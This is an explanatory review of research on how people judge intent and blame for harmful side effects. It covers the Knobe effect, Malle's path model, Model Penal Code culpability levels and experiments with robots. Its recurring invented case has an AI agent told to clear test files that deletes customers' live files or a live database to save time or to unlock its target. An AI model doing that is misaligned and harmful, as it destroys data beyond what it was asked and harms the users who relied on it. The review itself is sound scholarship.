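# How people judge intent when AI agents cause harmful side effects

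## What counts as a side effect, an intention and blame

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or submitting forms. Agents sometimes do what they were asked to do but damage something else in the process. People who hear of the damage want to know whether the agent did it on purpose and who deserves the blame. Most of the concepts in this section come from earlier work by psychologists, philosophers and lawyers on the same judgments about humans.

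In an invented case, a company tells an AI agent to clear old test files from a server. The agent does so, but also deletes live files that customers are using.

### Goal, means, side effect, accident

Clearing the test files is the agent's goal. Where the loss of the live files belongs depends on details that the short description leaves out. (For now, let words such as "notices" apply to the agent as they would to a human administrator.)

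Suppose a live database has locked the test files, and the agent deletes the database to release them. Losing the database is a means, because the agent causes the loss in order to reach its goal. Now suppose the test files and live files are in one folder. The agent lists the contents, notices the live files, and deletes the whole folder because one command is quicker than fifty. Losing the live files doesn't help the agent reach its goal, so it is a side effect, which the agent foresaw. If the agent instead deletes a test folder containing a hidden link to the live files, and nothing it has read mentions the link, the loss is still a side effect, but an unforeseen one, which most people would call an accident.

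Moral philosophers care about the line between means and side effect because of the doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this by contrasting a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die.

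The line is harder to draw than the bomber cases suggest. Philosophers disagree about whether a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades dies as a side effect of shielding them or as part of how he shields them. The folder case raises the same difficulty, because the agent chose to delete the folder and the live files were in it. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) offers a workable test. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about and adjusts their actions depending on whether it is happening, while someone who merely expects the result does neither. If a few live files had survived the command, an agent that intended to delete them would have gone back to do so, while an agent that wanted only the test files gone would have stopped.

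The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people first decide whether a harm was permissible and only then describe it as a means or a side effect. If so, the description depends on the moral judgment and cannot serve as neutral evidence for it.

### Four levels of culpability

Criminal lawyers use "mens rea" for the mental state that makes a harmful act culpable. The *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures, distinguishes four levels. The table gives the definitions that apply to a harmful result, each with a version of the file case.

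| Level | What it requires | The file case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The agent deletes the live database in order to unlock the test files |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The agent sees live files in the folder and deletes the folder anyway |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent finds signs that some files may be live, does not check, and deletes them |
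| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | The agent never looks at what the folder holds, though a careful administrator would |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The hidden-link case falls below all four levels if no reasonable administrator would have looked for the link.

Proof of a higher level also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so proof of purpose is enough where a statute requires knowledge. If a statute names no level, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The Code treats "intentionally" as a synonym for "purposely", so a foreseen side effect never counts as intentional, however certain it was, which is not how most people use the word. The Code applies to natural persons and, where relevant, corporations. An AI agent is neither, so the right-hand column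 uses legal terms without implying that anyone could prosecute the agent.

### Causing harm, acting wrongly, deserving blame

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and researchers now ask about each one separately. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) drop the word "responsibility" because earlier studies had used it for causation, obligation, intentionality and blame itself.

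Causal responsibility is the narrowest of these. It depends only on whether the files would still exist if the agent had not run the command. They would in every version of the case.

People judge actions as wrong, nearly always intentional ones. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2020) examined a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English and found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. People direct blame at whoever acted, and can also blame them for accidents. "How much blame does she deserve for what happened?" is ordinary English, but "how wrong was what happened?" did not occur in the corpus.

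Judgments of wrongness and blame also draw on different information. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which ratings of wrongness depended on what the person believed and wanted, whether or not harm resulted. Blame and punishment also depended on the outcome, so the same reckless act drew more blame when it happened to cause serious damage. Part of the increase arises because observers who see severe harm infer that the person was careless, but some of it, especially for punishment, remains after researchers account for perceived carelessness.

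In two studies that Malle cites, however, people gave nearly the same ratings whether they were asked about wrongness, blame or permissibility. He suspects this happened because the studies used rating scales for every question and asked about acts already done, but he grants that a systematic comparison would be better evidence than his conjecture. A result about how "wrong" people think an AI agent's action was should still not be treated as a result about how much they blame the agent.

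### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues describe how an observer gets from a bad event to a judgment of blame. They call their account the path model because the observer's reasoning branches partway through.

Blame starts when an observer notices an event that violates a norm, such as the loss of customers' files. The observer then looks for an agent that caused it. If a disk failed, people may be angry, but they have nobody to blame. If an agent caused the loss, the observer decides whether the agent did so intentionally, which is called an intentionality judgment.

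If the observer decides that the agent acted intentionally, they ask what its reasons were. Blame then ranges from minimal for good reasons to maximal for bad ones. For example, an agent that deleted live files to stop a virus from spreading would be blamed less than one that deleted them to save time.

If observers judge the harm unintentional, they stop considering the agent's reasons and ask whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. Capacity means that the agent could have foreseen the harm and had the practical means to avert it. Blame for an unintentional harm requires both obligation and capacity. Observers can easily ask the same questions about other parties, such as the engineer who gave the agent permission to delete live files or the company that kept no backup.

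Observers may judge a foreseen side effect to be intentional or unintentional. Either judgment can lead to heavy blame, but each directs attention to different facts. If observers treat the agent's awareness of the live files as a sign that it deleted them intentionally, they will want to know why it did so. If they call the deletion unintentional, they will treat the same awareness as evidence that the agent could have prevented it.

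The evidence for the model is fairly direct. Guglielmo and Malle gave people bare reports of bad events and let them ask any questions they liked. People largely asked in the predicted order, first about cause, then about intentionality, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. For unintentional events they often asked about preventability, but they also asked for background and about other people's involvement. In another experiment, Monroe and Malle told participants that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take for an accident, and then added a detail. Participants revised their blame more slowly when the detail was a reason, which required them to treat the act as intentional, than when it was about prevention.

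The part about obligation has less evidence behind it, since most studies use stories in which the duty is obvious. This gap matters for AI agents, because people may well disagree about who owed what to whom. In a rival account, the psychologist Mark Alicke proposed that observers react to the bad event first and then interpret causes and mental states in whatever way supports that reaction. Malle considers the evidence for this indirect, though he accepts that people have a lot of leeway when they imagine what someone could have known or done.

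The model also assumes that an agent can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Infants cannot, which is why people do not blame them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless applied the model to AI in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They turned its factors into yes-or-no questions for 199 mock jurors, who judged scenarios such as a data loss involving generative AI. The researchers left out the question about reasons because all the scenarios concerned unintentional harm.

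### Can a side effect be intentional?

Philosophers were debating whether a person can bring about a side effect intentionally before psychologists measured people's judgments about it. On what Bratman calls the simple view, a person does something intentionally only if they intend to do it. This view implies that nobody brings about a mere side effect intentionally, because nobody intends one.

Bratman rejects the simple view. In his main argument, a player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but each shot is hard, so trying both is a sensible way to improve his odds of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill, in the way he was trying to, and so hits it intentionally. If he also intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying for both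 in the same way. But it is irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen, and the player is not being irrational. So he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

A defender of the simple view can resist this. The philosopher Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, notes that anyone who thinks intentional action requires an intention will probably think the same of trying, so it does not help to say that the player was only trying. Speaks finds another of Bratman's examples more convincing, and this one bears on side effects. A runner enters a marathon knowing it will wear down her sneakers. She does not plan around wearing them down or look for ways to do it, so she does not intend to wear them down. Yet if the sneakers are a family heirloom and she notices the damage as she runs, Bratman thinks we would say she wears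 them down intentionally.

His explanation is that "intend" and "intentional" serve different purposes. Saying what someone intends helps to explain and predict their conduct. Calling an action intentional partly serves to mark what we may hold them responsible for, and people cannot escape responsibility for a bad result they foresaw by pleading that they did not want it. In the file case, we can therefore call the deletion intentional, and hold the agent to account for it, without claiming that the agent intended it. Saying that the agent intended the deletion means predicting that it would seek out live files again, which is a much more alarming claim and needs different evidence.

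Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, put this dispute to members of the public. He contrasted Bratman's view with that of Alfred Mele, who had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional. When Knobe asked people about a story involving a company chairman, their answers depended on whether the side effect was good or bad. Mele withdrew his claim in response to an early version of the paper. Knobe cautioned that ordinary usage does not settle the question, since people might be mistaken when they call side effects intentional.

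### How a vignette experiment works

Knobe's study and most of the studies behind the claims about AI are vignette experiments. Participants read a short invented story and answer questions about it. The researcher writes two or more versions that differ in one detail (Knobe changed "harm" to "help") and assigns each participant to a version at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail is the likely cause. Each participant usually sees only one version and so cannot tell what the researcher varied.

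Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, studied how people judge a robot that risks a harmful side effect. In their story, a farming robot uses a new fertiliser although it is aware of a 20% probability of polluting the groundwater. The researchers wrote six versions, combining three levels of robot sophistication with a harmless or a harmful ending, and divided 347 participants among them. Participants answered separate questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, about whether the robot knew of the risk, whether its action was wrong and how much blame it deserved.

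A 4 on the agreement questions is the midpoint, meaning the participant neither agrees nor disagrees. The blame question starts at 1 for no blame, so a participant who answers 4 is assigning a fair amount. Scales also differ between studies (Knobe's ran from 0 to 6), so raw scores from different studies can't be compared directly. It is safer to compare groups within a single study.

Effect sizes put that gap on a common footing. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. If answers typically spread by 1.5 points, a *d* of 0.5 means a gap of three quarters of a point. Kneer and Stuart report partial eta squared, which suits designs with more than two groups:

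partial η² = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Effect size runs from 0 to 1. The robot's described sophistication had an effect size of 0.347 on judgments of whether it knew the risk, 0.131 on blame and 0.003 on wrongness. The description strongly affected whether people said the robot knew the risk, had less effect on how much they blamed it, and hardly affected whether they called its action wrong. A *p*-value instead measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. One result had a *p*-value of 0.009 but an effect size of only 0.03, which the researchers judged too small to discuss.

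Vignettes are informative because researchers control the details, but this control also makes them unlike real incidents. A vignette tells participants what the agent was aware of, which is often in dispute after a real deletion. Kupfer and colleagues point out that mental states tend to be ambiguous in real wrongdoing, and they expect people to rely on outcomes even more outside the laboratory. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real Life Social Contexts*, criticize the field more broadly for sacrificing realism to gain experimental control.

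People's judgments about what a machine knows or intends are not evidence that it knows or intends anything. When participants agree that the farming robot "knew" of the risk, they are responding to a description, and their answers show which descriptions lead people to speak of knowledge. Kneer and Stuart warn against concluding from psychological language about AI systems that such systems are moral agents. Similarly, 36% of the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues assigned some fault to the AI system itself, although it cannot bear any under US tort law. To determine whether an agent that deleted live files intended to delete them, investigators need to examine its logs and apply formal tests of intent.

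## Experiments with human agents: why harmful side effects are called intentional

Knobe ran his 2003 experiments on people in a Manhattan public park. In the first, 78 people each read one of two versions of a story about a company. In one version, the vice-president proposes a new programme to the chairman that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

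Among readers of the harm story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the help story said that he did not help it intentionally. In both stories, he knows what will happen to the environment, does not care about it and has a different goal. People call a foreseen bad side effect intentional far more often than a foreseen good one, a pattern known as the side-effect effect or the Knobe effect.

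Knobe worried that the result might reflect how people think about corporations and pollution, so he moved the story to a battlefield. Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking the hill. In one version, the order moves the men into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it moves them out of the line of fire and saves them. Of those who read the first version, 77% said the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. Of those who read the second, 70% said he did not intentionally take them out of it.

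Participants also rated how much blame or praise the man deserved from 0 to 6, averaging 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise across the two experiments. These ratings correlated with the intentionality judgments at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Knobe suggested that people's greater readiness to blame than to praise might explain the whole effect. The correlation supports this less than it appears to, because he calculated it over harm and help readers together. Harm readers gave higher ratings and also said "intentionally" more often, which would produce a correlation in the combined group even if the two answers were unrelated among people who read the same story.

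### How well the effect replicates

*Many Labs 2* (2018), by Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, repeated Knobe's chairman study and found a larger gap between harm and help than he had. The chairman study was one of 28 published psychology findings the project repeated, of which only 15 produced a statistically significant result in the original direction. The project drew on 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and about half of the samples received each study. Across the whole project, results differed little between rich Western democracies and other societies.

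Inbar and colleagues applied the effect by treating intentionality judgments as a hidden sign of disapproval. Their 44 participants thought a director acted more intentionally when he encouraged gay kissing than when he encouraged kissing in general, and the judgment was strongest among people prone to disgust. *Many Labs 2* repeated the test with 7,117 people and found that the two ratings were practically identical and that proneness to disgust made very little difference. That leaves little support for inferring people's moral views from what they call intentional.

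The most precise estimate for the chairman story comes from Germany. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, added a slightly shortened translation to a long-running household survey and got answers from 2,295 randomly sampled residents. Earlier studies had used convenience samples, often of students. Of those who read the harm story, 90.5% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the help story, 92.5% said he did not help it intentionally. The gap between the two groups was 83 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's park study. On a scale from 1 to 6, average blame was 5.2 and average praise was 2.4.

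### Who departs from the pattern, and which stories do

About nine in ten Germans called the harm intentional, while about one in thirteen called the help intentional. First-generation immigrants were the clearest exception to this pattern. Other things being equal, they were 9.6 percentage points less likely than natives to call the harm intentional and 10.7 points more likely to call the help intentional. Second-generation immigrants did not differ from natives, and the researchers suspect that moral norms or language skills change as people settle. The gap between judgments of harm and help was also smaller among people with young children and members of religious communities. It was larger among managers and perhaps slightly larger among women, but did not vary with personality.

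Schmidt-Petri and colleagues present these group differences as leads for later studies, because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number. The differences also explain little, since the story a person read predicted their answer about as well on its own as it did combined with everything else about them. The researchers nevertheless conclude that no single explanation of the effect can be right for everyone. That conclusion seems too quick, because people might all reason in the same way but differ in how bad they think pollution is.

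Autistic adults show the effect too. Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, gave the chairman story to 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic people. Among the autistic participants, 92% called the harm intentional and 13% called the help intentional. The figures for the non-autistic participants were 82% and 12%.

Judgments of intent depend much more on the story than on who reads it. Lau and Reisenzein (2016), in *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*, tested 565 German speakers. In one story, an education minister approves a programme that will raise the quality of study and research but leave many applicants without a university place. Only 30% said he intentionally saw to it that they got no place. In another, a sniper fires at his target knowing that the muzzle flash will give him away, and 33%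 said he gave himself away intentionally. In the chairman story, tested in the same way, 76% said the side effect was intentional.

The researchers then had 45 students judge nine stories, most of them taken from earlier publications. A majority (58%) called the harm intentional only in the chairman's story, and the average across all nine was 32%. When the researchers rewrote the stories so that the agent wanted the bad result or used it as a means to his goal, the average rose to 81%. So people do distinguish side effects from means and goals, and for most of these stories they drew the distinction much as a philosopher would.

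Lau and Reisenzein used only bad side effects in their first three experiments, so those experiments can't show whether the asymmetry had disappeared. If 30% of people called a bad side effect intentional and 5% said the same of a good one, the asymmetry would remain. Pettit and Knobe argue in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment* that this difference is what needs explaining, whichever side of the midpoint the answers fall on. They cite work by Fiery Cushman, who wrote good and bad versions of 21 stories and found that, for every story, people were readier to say the agent "intended" the side effect in the bad version. The asymmetry therefore seems general, while the large majorities seem specific to the chairman story. To forecast how people will describe a deleted database, we need to know how many would call the deletion intentional, and the 82% from the chairman story is a poor guide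 to that.

### Moral judgment as part of the concept

Researchers have proposed many explanations of the effect, and each gives different grounds for expecting the asymmetry to persist or disappear when an AI agent replaces the chairman. Suppose the company leaves the decision to an AI agent instructed to maximise profit. The agent forecasts that the programme will harm (or help) the environment, and starts it. Later experiments test how people judge such cases.

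Knobe thinks people's moral view of the side effect helps determine whether they count it as intentional. They do not first settle what the chairman had in mind and then judge him morally. Pettit and Knobe introduce their proposed mechanism with an analogy. People will probably call room-temperature coffee cold and room-temperature beer warm, because they compare each drink with the temperature it ought to have.

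They think people treat attitudes in the same way. An agent's attitude to an outcome lies somewhere on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. People compare it with a default, the attitude they think the agent ought to have, and call the outcome intentional if the agent's attitude is more favourable than that. They think a chairman should be somewhat against harming the environment, so if he is indifferent, he is more favourable to harm than the default and they call the harm intentional. They don't call it intentional when an indifferent chairman helps the environment, because they think he should be somewhat in favour of helping.

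This mechanism isn't specific to the word "intentionally", so the asymmetry should appear with other words for attitudes. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. Pettit and Knobe collected all the figures except those for "desire", which they took from a study by Tannenbaum, Ditto and Pizarro.

| Statement about the agent | Bad side effect | Good side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Had a desire to bring it about | 3.4 | 1.6 |
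| Decided to bring it about | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Advocated it | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Was in favour of it | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Was opposed to it | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Most of the averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants tended not to agree that the agent desired the harm. But they disagreed less strongly when the side effect was bad. The last row is the best test, because there the theory predicts that the gap will reverse. In that story, a chief executive rejects a policy because it would reduce profits, and says he doesn't care about the environment. The policy would also have harmed the environment in one version and helped it in the other. As predicted, participants were more willing to say that he was opposed to helping the environment than that he was opposed to harming it. The experiments were small, with 37 to 62 philosophy students each.

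The main difficulty comes from another experiment in the same paper. A man presses random keys on a bomb's keypad, knowing that he has a one in ten million chance of hitting the right code. In one version he wants to defuse the bomb and save thousands of tourists, and in the other he wants to detonate it. Participants agreed almost equally strongly that he wanted the result (6.6 and 6.5). But they gave 5.6 to the statement that he "intended" to detonate the bomb and only 3.8 to the statement that he intended to defuse it. His attitude is plain in both versions. Only his expectation of success is borderline, and a theory about attitudes and defaults doesn't address that. Pettit and Knobe acknowledge this, and had already predicted that somebody would refute them by finding the effect in a wider range of cases than their theory covers.

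If the default shifts in this way, judgments about a machine in the chairman's place depend on what attitude people think the machine should have. If they expect it to be against environmental harm, its indifference will count as too favourable, just as the chairman's did, and they should also be more willing to say that it "decided" to harm the environment or was "in favour of" doing so. If they think a profit-maximising program isn't meant to have any attitude to the environment, the default is the same for harm and help, and the asymmetry should disappear.

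### The wish to blame

Alicke, who proposed the rival to the path model, and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer think people are making a mistake when they call the harm intentional. In their view, people do so because it would justify blaming the chairman.

The German survey is better evidence for this than Knobe's combined correlation, because it compares people who read the same story. Readers who called the harm intentional gave the chairman 5.3 out of 6 for blame, and those who did not gave him 3.7. A wish to blame would produce this difference, but so would judging the intention first and then assigning blame accordingly, as in the path model, and a correlation is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

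So the informative cases are those in which judgments of blame and intentionality differ. Managers in the German survey were more likely than other people to call the harm intentional, but they did not blame the chairman more. Hernández-Conde and Vicente found a larger difference with a story about a mayor who installs new street furniture to make the city look modern, knowing that it will make the city uglier and not caring. Among the autistic participants who read this story, 85% said that he made the city uglier intentionally, but only 27% thought badly of what he did. In the version where the furniture made the city more beautiful, 31% called that effect intentional. The asymmetry therefore appeared even though most of these participants had no blame to justify.

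The non-autistic participants showed the same pattern, but less strongly. About as many of them criticised the mayor for the ugly furniture (52%) as praised him for the beautiful furniture (55%), but almost twice as many called the ugliness intentional (65%) as called the beauty intentional (34%).

The study has two small weaknesses. The researchers asked whether the mayor "did the right thing" and counted disagreement as blame, though wrongness and blame are different judgments. They also checked whether 39 other people could tell side effects from means, and 31% of the answers about the street furniture were wrong. Someone who thinks the mayor made the city ugly in order to make it modern will naturally call the ugliness intentional. But that misreading should also raise the figure for beautiful furniture, so it doesn't readily explain the gap.

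The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area crucial for processing emotional responses, show the same tendency to call harmful side effects intentional. This is evidence against the idea that the harm story upsets people and the upset distorts their answers. A less emotional judgment of blame could still explain the effect.

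If people call harmful side effects intentional because they want to blame the agent, their judgments of an AI agent's intent should closely track how much they blame it. People who blame the AI agent less than they would blame a chairman should also call its harm less intentional. Pointing to a human culprit, such as an engineer who left the environment out of the agent's instructions, should make people even less likely to call the harm intentional, because they can blame the engineer instead. People who think a machine cannot deserve blame should be no more likely to call its harmful side effects intentional than its helpful ones.

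### What a "no" would imply

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman attribute the effect to what people want their answers to convey. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, so participants who don't want to excuse him answer "yes", whatever they believe about his state of mind. In the help story, they answer "no" because "yes" would sound like giving him credit.

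The best evidence for this comes from changing the wording of the question. Pettit and Knobe describe a study in which Hugh McCann gave people the harm story and asked about the chairman in three ways. 64% said he harmed the environment "intentionally", 42% said he "intended" to harm it, and 27% said that harming it was his "intention". Lau and Reisenzein found a similar drop in German, from 76% for "intentionally" to 32% for "intention". If people were simply reporting what they thought was in the chairman's mind, the figures should be closer. However, Bratman holds that a person can do something intentionally without intending it, which could also explain the drop.

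But participants usually have another way to express their disapproval. In the German survey, respondents had already said how much blame the chairman deserved when they reached the question about intention, so a "no" would hardly have let him off. Yet 90.5% said "yes". The asymmetry also persists when the wording changes. In another of Knobe's studies, 29% said that it was the chairman's "intention" to harm the environment, and nobody said that it was his intention to help it.

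Saying that a machine did not cause harm intentionally excuses it only if people think it could be guilty. On Adams and Steadman's account, people who regard the AI agent as a tool should therefore feel free to answer "no", and the asymmetry should be small among them. Some might still answer "yes" because they fear excusing the company that deployed it. A researcher could remove that worry by asking about the company first, and fewer people should then say that the machine caused the harm intentionally.

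### Ignored norms and costly mistakes

Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo think observers are reasoning sensibly. People follow norms for all sorts of reasons, so following one reveals little about a person. Ignoring a norm is more informative, since it shows that the person wanted something else enough to override it. The chairman shows what he is prepared to do for profit when he starts a programme that harms the environment, but observers learn almost nothing about him when the programme happens to help it.

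If this is right, norms unrelated to harm should also produce the effect. They did with the ugly street furniture, and in a story by Hernández-Conde and Vicente about a political candidate. The candidate answers the opposition with an argument, knowing that it will also give voters a wrong idea about the economy or, in the other version, a right one. Among the non-autistic participants, 74% said the candidate misled voters intentionally, and 26% said the candidate informed them intentionally. The gap was smaller than for environmental harm and larger than for ugliness.

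The weak point of this explanation is the claim that people infer the chairman's attitude from the norm he ignored, because he states his attitude outright. Lau and Reisenzein varied his statement so that he openly regretted the harm, said nothing about it or said that he didn't care. This made no significant difference to how many people called the harm intentional. When his aim was profit, as in the original, 82% did so after reading that he regretted the harm and 65% after reading that he didn't care. With only about 20 people per version, that difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if attitudes drove the effect. The result is as much a problem for Pettit and Knobe as for Uttich and Lombrozo, since regret should put the chairman on the other side of the default. The matter isn't settled, because an earlier study by Phelan and Sarkissian used a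 different story and found that fewer than half of participants called the side effect intentional when the agent said he felt terrible about it.

If this explanation is right, people's judgments of an AI agent should depend on whether the norm applied to it. If engineers had instructed the agent to avoid environmental harm and it went ahead anyway, its choice would reveal something about its priorities, and people should call the harm intentional. Without such an instruction, its disregard for the environment would reveal only what the engineers left out. The norm needn't be moral, so an agent that knowingly breaks a harmless rule about file names should also produce some asymmetry in people's judgments.

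Oda (2023), in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, starts from the idea that people use judgments of intent to predict what someone will do next. An observer judging a person who has caused harm can make two mistakes: seeing a hostile intention that isn't there, or missing a real one. If missing one usually does more harm, people are better off erring toward seeing it. Worse consequences would make that mistake more harmful, so they should also make people readier to see a hostile intention. Oda tested this with the lieutenant story. Participants again judged good and bad outcomes differently, but making the outcome more severe had no effect on how intentional they thought it was.

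The explanation Oda set out to test predicted a different result. The result is also a problem for the explanation based on the wish to blame, since people generally blame more when the damage is worse. It seems to conflict with the Spanish results too, because Hernández-Conde and Vicente suggest that the gap shrank from pollution to misinformation to ugliness because people thought each outcome less bad than the one before. Perhaps the kind of norm matters and the amount of damage does not, but none of the experiments covered here compared the two.

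If people guard against serious mistakes when they judge intent, their judgments of a machine should depend on what it will do next. An AI agent that the company keeps running, or runs in thousands of copies, could repeat the harm more often than any chairman, so people should be especially ready to see intention in it. They should be less ready if the company scraps the agent at the end of the story. Given Oda's own result, neither prediction deserves much confidence.

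### Boards and corporations

All of these explanations came from stories about one man who says what he thinks. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced him with a group. They first gave the chairman's lines to a company's board, which says that "we" don't care about the environment. Asked on a scale from 0 to 8 whether the board acted intentionally, 65 participants gave an average of 7.5 when it harmed the environment and 1.3 when it helped. Another 75 people rated blame for the harm and praise for the help, with averages of 7.2 and 3.5. Because nobody answered both questions, neither answer could have influenced the other.

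Participants might have been thinking of the people on the board, so in the next experiment every member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it. The board adopted it anyway in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Three quarters of the participants still said that the board harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% said that it helped the environment intentionally.

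The largest experiment, with 411 people, added the names of the three members and a decision-making procedure that left no room for their personal views. Some participants read that the members supported the programme and others that they opposed it. Participants gave the board 7.0 for intentional harm and 4.6 for intentional help. When the members had opposed the programme, participants held them less responsible personally but blamed or praised the board just as much. The board's asymmetry also remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for what each participant had said about the members, so people were not just adding up their opinions of three individuals.

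Participants also rated the members' own intentions. Opposition to the programme lowered those ratings by only about one point out of eight, from 6.0 to 5.1. This is surprising, because the story said that the members had tried to prevent the outcome and had no power over it. Either some participants didn't believe the story, or they judged the members by the group they belonged to.

The final experiment, with 206 participants, used a scenario with no characters. A fictitious corporation called ACME Inc. launches a programme. Data suggest that the programme will raise profits and also harm (or help) the environment, and ACME proceeds in line with its business policies. Of the participants who read about harm, 87% said that ACME harmed the environment intentionally, while 44% of those who read about help said that it helped intentionally. Average blame was 7.1 and average praise was 4.1.

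The 44% is much higher than the 21% who said the same of the board in the first experiment, and the obvious difference between the stories is that ACME never says it doesn't care. Harm ratings were similar (7.5 for the board, 6.8 for ACME), while help ratings were higher for ACME (4.1, against 1.3 for the board). The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different people and the stories differ in other ways. But it suggests that part of the gap in the chairman story comes from his declaration of indifference, which makes people less likely to credit him with helping but has little effect on how they judge the harm. An AI agent that starts the programme without comment is more like ACME than like the chairman, so these figures would lead us to expect a smaller gap for it even if people judged machines exactly as they judge corporations.

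The group results also remove one reason to expect machines to be exempt from the asymmetry, since it does not require a single human mind. People attribute intentional harm to a board whose procedures led to a decision no member agreed with, and to a corporation when they know only its data and policies. But corporations have people in them, and participants may have pictured those people and thought they could stop the programme. If observers judge an AI agent more leniently than ACME, the absence of such people would be the first explanation to consider.

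## Experiments that replace the human with a machine

Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, tested whether the side-effect effect extends to machines. They asked people about a human, a humanoid robot or an android whose action had a good or a bad side effect. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape but is plainly a machine, while an android looks much like a real person. People judged the bad side effect more intentional than the good one when the agent was a human or an android. The researchers found no such effect for the humanoid robot.

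Kegel and Ghanem conclude that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. They may be right, but finding a gap for the android and none for the humanoid robot doesn't show that the two gaps differ. Two gaps of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. The abstract reports the pattern but not the averages, so it doesn't rule this out.

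The researchers also tested whether existing explanations of the side-effect effect could account for the android result. They used a mediation analysis, which checks whether the gap between harm and help shrinks once the calculation includes a third measurement, such as how much each participant blamed the agent. None of the explanations accounted for the gap. Perhaps people judge androids in some other way, but a questionnaire that measured blame or attitudes crudely would give the same result.

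Looks seem to affect moral judgment more generally. Kneer and Stuart cite work by Malle and others in which people's judgments of machines were closer to their judgments of humans when the machines looked human than when they looked mechanical. But the effect doesn't always appear. Isguzar (2020), in *How Much Do You Blame a Robot That Harms Someone?*, gave 102 people two stories about a lab assistant called Grace, who puts white powder in a friend's coffee. A picture showed Grace as the simple humanoid robot Nao, the far more lifelike robot Sophia, or a human. Participants blamed Grace more when she believed the powder was poison than when she thought it was sugar, but her appearance made no significant difference. Only 34 people saw each picture, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Isguzar takes this experiment and a second one together as some evidence that human-like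 robots attract more blame.

### Stories that leave out the agent's state of mind

In Knobe's story, the chairman hears about the harm in advance and says he doesn't care. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* tested what happens without such details, using stories about humans and humanoid robots whose actions had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the agent's mental states, participants rated the human's action as more intentional if the consequences were bad, as in Knobe's experiments. After the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified their question about moral responsibility, participants instead rated both humans' and robots' actions as more intentional if the consequences were good.

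The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't describe a culpable state of mind. Another possible explanation is that the edited stories no longer made clear that the agent foresaw the result, so readers could take a good result as the agent's goal and a bad one as an accident. The story about the ACME corporation fits this explanation. It left out ACME's attitude but included what its data predicted, and most participants still called the harm intentional. A news report that an AI agent deleted a database often leaves out what the agent had read beforehand. People who see only that report may be more likely to call the deletion an accident than people who also see a log in which the agent listed the live files.

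Students also rated good behaviour as more intentional than bad in an experiment by Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), reported in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. The 90 students saw pictures of "Ellis", who was either a person or a humanoid robot, doing eight things in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass or lying about having cooked the dinner. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average intentionality rating was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. The difference between good and bad behaviour appeared for both, which is unsurprising because burning a cake and breaking a glass are usually accidents.

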